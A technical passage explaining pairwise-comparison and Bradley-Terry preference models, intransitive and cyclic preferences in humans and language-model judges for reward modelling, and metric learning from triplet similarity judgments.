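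Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, because the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority. But Bradley-Terry adds the log-odds of the first two pairs, 0.85 each, to get 1.69, which would require people to choose A over C 84% of the time. Thurstone's model would require 85%.

The table shows the results of fitting the Bradley-Terry model. The two fits assume unlimited data, and the counts are for the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C, in that order.

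| | True | Required by the first two pairs | Fit, counts 1:1:1 | Fit, counts 1:10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A over B) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| P(B over C) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| P(A over C) | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |

When every pair is compared equally often, the model gets the ranking right but predicts the most lopsided result for the pair on which people are most evenly split. When A–B comparisons are rare, it ranks B above A, although 70% of people prefer A.

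No other link function would fit here, because P(A over C) is 0.60 and strong transitivity requires at least 0.70. If P(A over C) were 0.75, strong transitivity would hold. Bradley-Terry would still not fit, but an additive model could, with equal score gaps between neighbouring options and a link that gives 0.70 for one gap and 0.75 for two. With only three options, a suitable link exists for practically any probabilities that satisfy strong transitivity, but with four it may not.

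Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate this with four imaginary cars. Their fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and they also rank in that order for comfort. If one car is better by at least 10 kilometres per litre, people always choose it. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some randomness. Fuel therefore decides between cars 2 and 4, and comfort decides the other comparisons in this list:

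- Car 1 over car 2: 6/8
- Car 3 over car 4: 5/8
- Car 1 over car 3: 7/8
- Car 2 over car 4: 8/8

Under additivity, the first two figures mean that s(1) − s(2) is larger than s(3) − s(4). Rearranging gives s(1) − s(3) larger than s(2) − s(4), so people should choose car 1 over car 3 more reliably than car 2 over car 4. They do the opposite, so additivity fails for every increasing link. The preferences can still satisfy strong transitivity, for example if people choose car 2 over car 3 70% of the time.

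The cars also show that a model can fit a loop-free comparison graph perfectly and still make bad predictions. If the 8/8 is changed to 99%, so that the log-odds are finite, and people compare only car 1 with car 3, car 3 with car 4, and car 4 with car 2, the model fits all three results perfectly. But it implies odds of 7 × 5/3 × 1/99 for car 1 over car 2, a probability of 0.11, when the true probability is 0.75. The model gives car 2 a very high score because people almost always choose it over car 4, but they do so only because the difference in fuel economy crosses a threshold.

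Shah and colleagues prove that for any number of options from four up, some strongly transitive preferences differ from every additive model by at least a fixed average squared error, which does not shrink as the number of options grows.

Strong transitivity helps a learner in two ways. First, if people prefer A to B, then A does at least as well as B against every third option, so A has the higher average win rate. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons per pair ranks options by average win rate, so it orders every pair as the majority does. Second, the probabilities are easier to estimate. With one comparison of each pair among n options, the best estimator's worst-case average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, almost as fast as under an additive model, although Shah and colleagues suspect that this estimator is impractical to compute for large n.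 In the worst case, assuming only weak or moderate transitivity gives estimates little better than assuming nothing.

Similar failures occur in games. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo ratings fail to extract the transitive component of some elementary transitive games. The 60–40 split described earlier also contains no cycle, yet the fit ranks B above A even though A beats both of its rivals. The paper also proposes a different ranking system, which predicted the results of real games significantly better than Elo. Because this evidence comes from games, where one strategy may be particularly good against another, it does not establish how common the problem is in human preferences.

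### Separating score differences from cycles

The loop sums show whether Bradley-Terry scores exist, but a learner may also want to know how much of the data the scores leave unexplained. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, answer this by treating the data as a flow along the edges of the comparison graph, with one number per compared pair that changes sign when the pair is reversed. Log-odds are one possible choice of number. The *Hodge decomposition* splits the flow into three parts:

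- Score differences, or the *gradient* part. This is the set of score gaps closest to the data in the least-squares sense, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons.
- Local cycles, or the *curl* part. The curl of a triangle is the sum ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A), and this part accounts for every triangle whose curl is not zero.
- Global cycles, or the *harmonic* part. This flow sums to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loop.

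The last two together make up the cyclic component. The three parts are unique and orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the data when all are weighted in the same way. A flow of constant size c around a loop with equal counts is a simple example of this orthogonality. If we multiply the flow by the score gap at each step and add up the products, we get c times the sum of the gaps, which is zero because the loop ends where it began. Lim (2015), in *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, derives the full result using only linear algebra.

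When people compare all pairs equally often, each option's score in the gradient part is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of options. For the 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 example:

s(A) = (0.85 + 0.41) / 3 = 0.42

s(B) = (−0.85 + 0.85) / 3 = 0

s(C) = (−0.41 − 0.85) / 3 = −0.42

Subtracting these score gaps from the log-odds leaves the cyclic component.

| | Log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic component |
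|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −0.84 | 0.43 |
| Sum around the loop | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Sum of squares | 1.60 | 1.05 | 0.55 |

The cyclic component is one third of the curl for each of the three pairs, and it accounts for 35% of the sum of squares. In the cycle where each option beats the next 70% of the time, the scores are all zero and its share is 100%. With real answers, sampling noise alone produces some cyclic component, so we need a statistical test to tell whether it is too large to be explained by noise.

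Preferences can have a cyclic component without forming a preference cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, derive how large the component can be before each kind of transitivity fails. They use numerical strengths of preference, but the same arithmetic applies to log-odds. Let the score gap between neighbours be α, and let the cycle add β to A over B, B over C and C over A. The log-odds are then α + β for both neighbouring pairs and 2α − β for A over C. Additivity with the logistic link requires β = 0, and strong transitivity requires α to be at least 2β. Weak transitivity requires α to be at least β/2, so a preference cycle appears only if β is more than twice α. In the example α is 0.42 and β is 0.43, so the preferences are weakly but not strongly transitive.

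The harmonic part can be nonzero only when some pairs have not been compared. Suppose people compare four options in a ring, A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and choose the first of each pair 70% of the time. There are no triangles, so there is no curl, but the log-odds sum to 3.39 around the ring and the whole flow is harmonic. If people also compare A with C, the ring splits into two triangles whose curls add up to 3.39, so at least one triangle is inconsistent whatever the new answers are. Jiang and colleagues give a six-option example in which every triangle is consistent but the loop through all six options is not.

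Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the cyclic component is mostly curl, the ranking may be reliable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one. For example, diners may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This is only a rule of thumb, because the options in a triangle are neighbors in the comparison graph but can be far apart in the ranking. The triangle in the table above includes both the top and the bottom option.

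The size of the cyclic component depends on the scale. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.845 fit Bradley-Terry almost exactly and have practically no curl in log-odds, but the curl is 0.11 if the flow is the difference between the two options' win rates. With four or more options, the same cyclic component can come from different sets of triangles. Singh and Davidov show that a cycle through options 2, 3 and 4 is also a combination of three cycles that each include option 1. They therefore look for the description with the fewest triangles, which requires assuming that the true structure is simple.

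### Cycles from people who are each consistent

Neither curl nor a preference cycle shows that any one person is inconsistent. Suppose everyone has a fixed ranking and always follows it, so that P(A over B) is simply the share of people who rank A above B. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C. The share of people who do both of the first two is at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1, so P(A over C) cannot be lower than that. Rearranging gives the condition for a mixture of rankings:

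P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This condition must hold for every ordered choice of three options. Applying it in both directions around a triangle shows that P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) must lie between 1 and 2. For up to five options, the condition is also sufficient, so if every triple satisfies it, some population of people with consistent rankings would produce exactly those probabilities.

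A three-option cycle in which each option beats the next 60% of the time passes the test, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is below 1. For example, a population produces this cycle if 26.7% of people have each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and 6.7% have each of the other three. A 70% cycle fails, since 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. The limit is 2/3, reached when the population is split equally among ABC, BCA and CAB. Longer cycles have a higher limit. Any ranking agrees with at most three of the four preferences in a four-option cycle, so the four probabilities average at most 3/4, and a 70% cycle through four options could come from people who each have a consistent ranking.

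The 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 example passes as well. These probabilities would arise if 60 people out of 100 ranked the options A, B, C, 20 ranked them C, B, A, 10 ranked them B, C, A and 10 ranked them C, A, B. Si gives a similar explanation for results from a snack experiment. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. Strong transitivity would require KitKat to be chosen over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time. But the same figures would arise if each person had a fixed ranking, with 39% putting fruit snacks first, the rest putting KitKat first, and suitable second choices in each group. The probabilities alone cannot show whether this explanation is right.

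The condition also applies to one person whose ranking changes from one question to the next. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it this way to 15 choices for each of the ten pairs among five items.

Neither this condition nor weak transitivity implies the other, as *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026) points out. The three equal groups satisfy the condition but have a preference cycle. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60 have no cycle but fail the condition, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds 1.

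Real people also waver in their choices. Si shows that for up to six options, this randomness does not widen the range of probabilities a crowd can produce, provided that each person's own probabilities satisfy strong transitivity. A 70% cycle among three options therefore cannot come from a crowd in which everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with personal scores. If each person only has to be weakly transitive, the probabilities around the triangle can sum to as much as 2.5, which allows a cycle of up to 83%.

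With more than five options, the inequality is still necessary but not sufficient, and nobody has a complete list of the further conditions. Si gives an example with seven options in a fixed order. People choose almost at random between options one or two places apart, but almost always choose the higher option when the two are three or more places apart. Every triple satisfies the inequality, yet no mixture of rankings produces these probabilities. To split evenly on every nearby pair, about half the population would have to reverse each one, and no mixture of rankings can include all those reversals without also reversing some of the distant pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

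## How often human preferences are inconsistent, and why

People who each have consistent preferences can still produce a preference cycle when their answers are pooled. To find out whether individuals are inconsistent, an experimenter has to ask one person the same questions many times.

### Tversky's gambles

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which the psychologist Amos Tversky designed to produce a cycle of preferences. He offered people five gambles, each of which gave some chance of winning a prize and otherwise paid nothing.

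| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as a shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference in chances and take the larger prize, choosing gamble 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 4 and 4 over 5. The difference in chances between gambles 1 and 5 is easy to see, so the same people might choose 5 over 1, which would complete a cycle.

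Tversky gave 18 students a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Those eight then chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, and most of them produced the predicted cycle. Because Tversky selected both the gambles and the people, the experiment can show that such cycles occur but not how common they are. However, Iverson and Falmagne (1985) reanalysed the data with a more suitable test in *Statistical Issues in Measurement* and found that only one of the eight people significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

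In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) objected to weak stochastic transitivity as a criterion because it concerns the majority of a person's answers, and a person may rank the gambles differently on different occasions. Suppose someone is equally likely, at each question, to hold any of the rankings 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123 and 51234. Each ranking is transitive, but over many questions this person chooses 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 4, 4 over 5 and 5 over 1, each 80% of the time.

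The mixture-of-rankings inequality from the previous section holds for people whose ranking changes from one choice to the next but is always transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues applied it to Tversky's data and to data from other studies that had reported intransitive choices. They also ran a new experiment with three sets of five gambles, in which 18 people chose between each pair of gambles in a set 20 times. One set was Tversky's, with the prizes raised to current values. Most of the old and new data were compatible with people varying among transitive rankings.

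Choices that are compatible with a mixture of rankings don't prove that a person has no stable cycles, because 20 answers per pair leave a lot of room for error. If a person has a true 75% cycle among three options, the three probabilities add up to 2.25, above the limit of 2 for any mixture of rankings. But with 20 answers per pair, the excess is only about 1.5 standard errors, so a test would often miss it. The analysis also treats repeated answers as independent, which they may not be if people remember their earlier choices. The test is still demanding with five options, because all ten triples must satisfy the inequality, so it is informative that most people passed. Based on the two experiments, stable cycles within one person seem possible but uncommon, at least for gambles.

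### Contradictions without repetition

Contradictions are very common when each person is asked about a pair only once, as in most studies. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Non-Transitive Pair Comparison Data*, asked 46 listeners which of two synthesised sounds gave a stronger sense of human movement. The 12 sounds were based on the recorded motion of a cellist's bow. Each listener heard 30 of the 66 possible pairs and had to choose even when unsure. The answers of 37 listeners (80%) contained a contradiction.

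Mistakes in 10% of answers could explain the 80% figure even if no listener had cyclic preferences. If a person has a fixed ranking and reverses each answer with probability ε, three answers about three options form a cycle with probability ε(1 − ε). At an error rate of 10% this is 9% for a single triple, but 30 pairs chosen at random contain about 20 complete triples. By a rough calculation, about three quarters of listeners would then have at least one cycle of three, and longer cycles would raise the figure further.

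Crispino and colleagues assume that every listener has a ranking of the sounds and that all contradictions are mistakes. In one version of their model, every pair has the same error rate. In the other, listeners make more mistakes on similar sounds. Listeners who mostly confuse similar sounds can make many mistakes and still look fairly consistent. Reversing two neighbours in a ranking gives another valid ranking, so that mistake alone never causes a cycle, but reversing the top and bottom sounds creates a cycle with every sound in between.

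### Condorcet's paradox

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking and makes no mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in 1785, and it is now called *Condorcet's paradox*. The standard example is the three people in the first section, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied how often majority cycles should occur with chatbot responses. When they drew at random the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the populations had a cycle. If three people each pick a ranking at random, the chance of a cycle is similar, at 5.6%, because 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible sets of rankings produce one.

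With more responses, at least one cycle soon becomes hard to avoid. Suppose 300 responses are divided into 100 separate groups of three. If the three people rank at random, each group has an independent 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that no group contains one is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore over 99%, even without counting triples that span different groups.

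Liu and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming that all rankings are equally likely. They use the *Luce model*, which gives each response a positive weight. A labeler (a person who ranks the responses) picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and continues to the end. The weights attach to responses, not to whole rankings. There are at least three labelers, each of whom draws one ranking independently, and the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds. Then for n responses

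P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of labelers and the bounds.

The theorem does not support Liu and colleagues' broad conclusion that systems trained with RLHF "will fail to effectively represent human preferences". Under the Luce model, a labeler's preference between any two responses follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the weights as strengths, so a single score reproduces the population's comparison probabilities exactly. The cycles arise because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. If three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three forms a cycle 2.5% of the time. A very large panel almost never does, because its vote shares closely match the true probabilities of 67%, 67% and 80%. The theorem holds the panel fixed while the number of responses grows, so it does not establish a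 limit on how well a reward can describe the wider population.

A cycle among responses may also have no effect on what a system produces. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first beats the second 51% of the time, the second beats the third 51% of the time, and the third beats the first 54% of the time. But the fourth beats each of the others, 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so a system that produces the fourth response is unaffected by the cycle among the other three. More generally, if there are no ties, the responses fall into tiers, where every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one and cycles occur only within a tier. A cycle affects the choice of the best response only if it is in the top tier.

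The number of cycles is also a poor guide to how much of the data a score gets wrong. For a panel of three under the Luce model, the chance that a given triple forms a cycle is at most 1 in 18, whatever the weights. Adding responses makes it more likely that a cycle exists somewhere but does not make cycles more frequent per triple.

Under the same assumptions, a response that beats all the others also becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. Liu and colleagues show that for three labelers its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and for larger panels it falls faster, at close to 1/n. With many responses, the top tier therefore usually contains a cycle. This result depends on the weights staying within fixed bounds, so that the best response has more and more rivals of comparable quality as n grows. It gives little reason for concern if a few answers to a prompt are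 far better than the rest. Cycles at the top are likely when hundreds of answers are about equally good, but they also matter less then, because no response is strongly preferred in the wider population. A later section covers methods that choose a mixture of responses in such cases.

### People judging chatbot answers

Measuring how often people's preferences between chatbot answers are cyclic requires the same people to judge all three pairs among three answers. Common data sets are not collected this way. MultiPref, with about 10,000 comparisons, has only two answers in each example, so no cycle can appear. In HelpSteer2, with about 12,000, annotators score each answer separately and the preference is the difference between the scores, so no single annotator's preferences can be cyclic. SHP-2 takes its preferences from vote totals on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and preferences based on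 totals cannot be cyclic, even if voters would have given cyclic answers when asked about each pair. A Bradley-Terry model may fit such data well partly because of how they were collected.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often annotators disagree, using the individual judgments behind MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

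Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to differences in taste. They read samples of the diverging pairs and noted the likely causes, often several for one pair. Length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and format in 20% and 32%. In about a fifth of the pairs from each dataset, the prompt was unclear and the two answers were based on different readings of it. Outright errors in an answer were a likely cause in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

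The divergence rates alone would not show that annotators' preferences differ. If four annotators share the same preference on every pair but each gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at least one will disagree with the others on 34% of pairs, which is not far below the MultiPref figure. Reading the examples does not settle the question either, because when two answers differ only in length, some annotators may have a preference while others choose at random. Stronger evidence is that annotators had clear preferences in opposite directions on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, which is harder to attribute to carelessness.

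Asking the same people again separates the two explanations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that use stored information about them. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

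| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If each person has a stable preference and misreports it at random, 68% agreement corresponds to an error rate of 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If a person then judged each pair among three answers once, the judgments would form a cycle 16% of the time, even if the person's actual preferences had no cycle. A measured human cycle rate of 10% or 15% would therefore not be evidence against a single score unless the questions were repeated.

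With 75 comparisons, the 68% figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way, and probably more because only ten people took part. The gap between "slightly" and "much" could be due to chance. The other 32% may not all be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same", which would count as a failure to repeat the preference. However, the study selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, which should have made them easier to judge consistently.

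### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human annotators with a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. Having a model compare every pair is practical, so cycle rates are easier to obtain. But these rates measure the models' inconsistency, so they cannot replace the missing human rates.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three model judges on long answers to open questions and found cycles of three in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used answers from UltraFeedback and found cycles in 10.8% of samples for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0% when the judges assessed only how well the answers followed instructions. These models all date from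 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may do better or worse.

A judge can have few cycles and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would have no cycles. GPT-4o had less than a third as many cycles as Gemini-2.5-flash, but in the tests by Jahan and colleagues it agreed with human preferences only slightly more often (69% against 68%).

Random noise is unlikely to be the main cause of these cycles, because in their comparison with human preferences, Jahan and colleagues set the judges to the lowest level of randomness, asked each question three times and took the majority answer. *Position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, can produce cycles without any randomness. Suppose a judge cannot tell three answers apart and always picks the one shown first. If the prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A, its choices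 form a cycle, and repeating the prompts in the same order gives the same cycle. If the order in each prompt is random, the choices form a cycle a quarter of the time, the same rate as if each choice were made by coin toss.

Jahan and colleagues also swapped the two answers in each prompt. Agreement with human preferences fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-flash and 1.7 for Llama-4-Scout, and rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o. The judges with more cycles were also more sensitive to order, although three models are too few to establish a link. These net changes understate how many individual verdicts changed, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out.

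The usual remedy is to ask in both orders. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) shows that accuracy depends on how the two results are combined. A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict. If it gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, taking a verdict from each order produces a tie, while averaging the probabilities first gives 0.65, a preference for A. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, averaging first raised accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, from 56.7% to 73.1%. This suggests that in many cases where the judge's verdicts contradicted each other, its probabilities still contained a usable preference.

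The order of the answers is not the only cause of cycles, since Tripathi and colleagues found cycles while varying it. Arbitrary choices between equally good answers can also easily form a cycle, and model judges may make many such choices because they rarely declare a tie. Given two answers that followed their instructions equally well, four open models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When the same models scored each answer separately, they gave identical scores to 85% to 93% of the pairs.

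Style also influences judges more in direct comparisons than when they score answers separately. Tripathi and colleagues had another model rewrite the answer a judge had rejected in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering tone, with instructions to leave the content unchanged. The judges then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored the answers separately.

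### Telling the causes apart

Each cause of inconsistency predicts a different result when an experimenter repeats a question, swaps the order or separates the answers by person.

| Cause | Same person, same question again | Order swapped | Answers separated by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifts between attributes | The cycle returns | The cycle remains | The cycle remains |
| Pooled annotators | Each person gives the same answer | No change | The cycle disappears |
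| Order effects | Same answer if the order is the same | The answer often changes | The cycle can remain until the order is balanced |
| Noise | Answers vary, but proportions settle down | No systematic change | Cycles remain but fade with repetition |

Cycles caused by shifting attention should also appear only among options that trade one attribute against another, with steps on one of them too small to notice, as in Tversky's gambles. Chatbot answers could have this structure if, for example, each of five answers were slightly more thorough and noticeably longer than the one before. An annotator might prefer the shorter answer in every neighbouring pair, but prefer the fifth to the first because the first leaves out too much. Making all the answers equally long should remove the cycle. The experiments with rewritten answers show that style can sway a model judge's verdict, but did not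 test for this pattern.

If a cycle comes from pooling people with different preferences, their disagreement should be stable. The people who preferred the short answer last week should prefer it again this week, and they should tend to prefer short answers on other prompts too. Pooling people with consistent rankings also cannot produce a three-option cycle in which each option beats the next more than 2/3 of the time. A 75% cycle that persists with plenty of data must therefore have some other cause.

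Showing each pair of answers in both orders equally often removes the cycles due to position bias, but can leave a small misfit to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose being shown first adds 2 to an answer's score gap over the other answer, and being shown second subtracts 2. Averaged over both orders, the probability that the better answer is preferred is 0.61 for a true gap of 1 and 0.74 for a true gap of 2. These probabilities rank the answers correctly, but a Bradley-Terry model that fits the 0.61 predicts 0.71 for the larger gap.

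Noise can also cause a misfit, depending on which pairs it affects. If the error rate falls along the logistic curve as the score gap grows, the Bradley-Terry model fits. But suppose people make mistakes 20% of the time on every pair, however different the options are. They then choose A over B, B over C and A over C 80% of the time each. These preferences contain no cycle, but if the first two proportions are 80%, the Bradley-Terry model implies 94% for A over C. Repeating the questions makes the discrepancy easier to see, because all three proportions settle at 80%.

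## How a distance is fitted to similarity judgments

A learner fits distances to triplet comparisons much as it fits scores to preference comparisons, by adjusting them to make the observed answers more probable. If the learner has only people's answers, it can place the items on a map. If it also has a list of features for each item, it can learn how much each feature contributes to the distance.

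For either method, let d be the model's distance and let "chosen" mean the item the person called more similar to the reference. The fit depends on one number per triplet:

z = d²(reference, other item) − d²(reference, chosen item)

The model's prediction matches the answer when z is positive. Squaring the distances simplifies the fitting without changing which item is nearer. The metric is d rather than its square, because squared distances can break the triangle inequality. For example, points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is greater than 1 + 1.

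### Placing items on a map

*Stochastic triplet embedding*, which Laurens van der Maaten and Kilian Weinberger introduced in 2012, gives each item coordinates in a space with a few dimensions. The model's probability for the observed answer is σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, and the loss is

L = Σ log(1 + exp(−z))

The fit uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with each item's score replaced by minus its squared distance from the reference. Each gradient step pulls the chosen item and the reference together and pushes the other item and the reference apart.

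*Generalized non-metric multidimensional scaling*, which Sameer Agarwal and colleagues published in 2007, uses the hinge loss instead:

L = Σ max(0, 1 − z)

A triplet stops contributing to the loss once the other item's squared distance exceeds the chosen item's by at least 1. Without this margin, the learner could put every item at the same point, where no item is farther from the reference than any other. Kumar and Dasgupta (2024) similarly point out in *Learning Smooth Distance Functions via Queries* that a distance equal to 1 for every pair of different items satisfies any set of answers of the form "at least as close".

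Straight-line distances between points are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, as a metric requires. The 2007 method adjusts a matrix K of inner products between items rather than their coordinates, with d²(i, j) = K(i, i) − 2K(i, j) + K(j, j). To ensure that some set of real coordinates produces K, the method requires K to be *positive semidefinite* (vᵀKv ≥ 0 for every list of real numbers v), which is equivalent. Two different items can still have the same coordinates, so the metric rule that only identical items have zero distance needs a separate check.

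The constraint applies to the fitted distances whether or not people's judgments satisfy it. The person from the first section judges the husky closer to the wolf than to the poodle, the wolf closer to the poodle than to the husky, and the poodle closer to the husky than to the wolf. Each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in the three values of z, so these values add up to zero, and the logistic loss is lowest when all three are zero. The fit therefore places the animals in an equilateral triangle or all on one point, and gives every answer a probability of one half. A Bradley-Terry model also gives every answer a probability of one half when it is fitted to a balanced preference cycle.

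Even perfect data leave a map partly undetermined, because rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole map changes no distances. Kumar and Dasgupta call two distance functions triplet-equivalent if they imply the same answer to every triplet question, so such functions cannot be distinguished using triplet data. For a finite set of n items, they show that a learner can find an equivalent function by taking each item as the reference and sorting the others by their closeness to it, which takes about n² log₂ n questions. With 100 items, this is about 66,000 questions, compared with 485,100 possible triplets. The function can use ranks as distances, with 1 for the nearest item, 2 for the next and so on. These ranks need not be symmetric, because the wolf may be the item nearest the husky while another item is nearer the wolf. The procedure assumes that people never make mistakes.

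### Weighting known features

A map has no place for a new item until people have compared it with the others. A distance based on features does not have this problem. The most common choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which for two lists of features x and y is

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y))

where M is a symmetric matrix. Its diagonal entries are the weights of the features, and the others describe how features interact. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shoe buyer whose favourite material changes with the price, which separate weights on price and material cannot represent.

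The learner now minimises either of the two losses above by changing M, which must again be positive semidefinite so that no squared distance is negative. Such a matrix can be written as LᵀL, so the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance after the linear transformation L. If M gives a feature no weight, items that differ only in that feature have zero distance. A strict metric therefore needs M to be positive definite, which means that vᵀMv is above zero for every nonzero v.

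Both losses are convex in M because z is a weighted sum of the entries of M. The Bradley-Terry loss is likewise convex in the scores. But this form of distance is restrictive, because a given difference in features has the same effect wherever it occurs. For example, a difference of one spoonful of sugar adds as much distance between two sweet drinks as between two bitter ones.

### One triplet, step by step

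Suppose the reference is at (0, 0), the candidates are at (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), and the person calls the second candidate more similar to the reference. With feature weights w₁ and w₂, the squared distances from the reference are w₁ for the first candidate and 1.5² w₂ = 2.25 w₂ for the second. Equal weights of 1 give distances of 1 and 2.25, so the model wrongly predicts that the first candidate is more similar.

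The model agrees with the person if w₁ is greater than 2.25 w₂. The person must care more than twice as much about a unit of squared difference in the first feature as in the second. Here z = w₁ − 2.25 w₂, and the derivatives of the logistic loss are

∂L/∂w₁ = −(1 − σ(z))

∂L/∂w₂ = 2.25 (1 − σ(z))

A gradient step therefore raises the first weight and lowers the second by 2.25 times as much. The table shows the result with a step size of 0.1.

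| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Squared distance to (1, 0) | Squared distance to (0, 1.5) | Probability of the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.86 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.43 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 0.01 | 1.44 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

At the fourth step, the prediction changes to match the person's answer. The eleventh step would make both w₂ and the squared distance to the second candidate negative, but the constraint prevents this by holding w₂ at zero. w₁ still grows without limit, like the score of an option that won every comparison, so learners also limit or penalise the size of M.

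This triplet has no effect on the interaction between the features, because each candidate differs from the reference in only one of them, but it changes the distance between any two other items that differ in either feature. On a map, the same answer would move only the three items in the question.

### Curved distances and how much data they need

A *kernel* lets the same method learn distances that are not linear in the features. It is a function that gives the inner product of two items after a mapping φ turns each into a longer list of features, such as all squares and products of the original ones. The learner then fits a linear transformation L of the longer lists, with d(x, y) = ‖Lφ(x) − Lφ(y)‖. The space of these lists, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, can have infinitely many dimensions. Tatli, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Metric Learning in an RKHS* that the learner can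 still find the best fit by solving a convex problem in which M has one row and one column per item.

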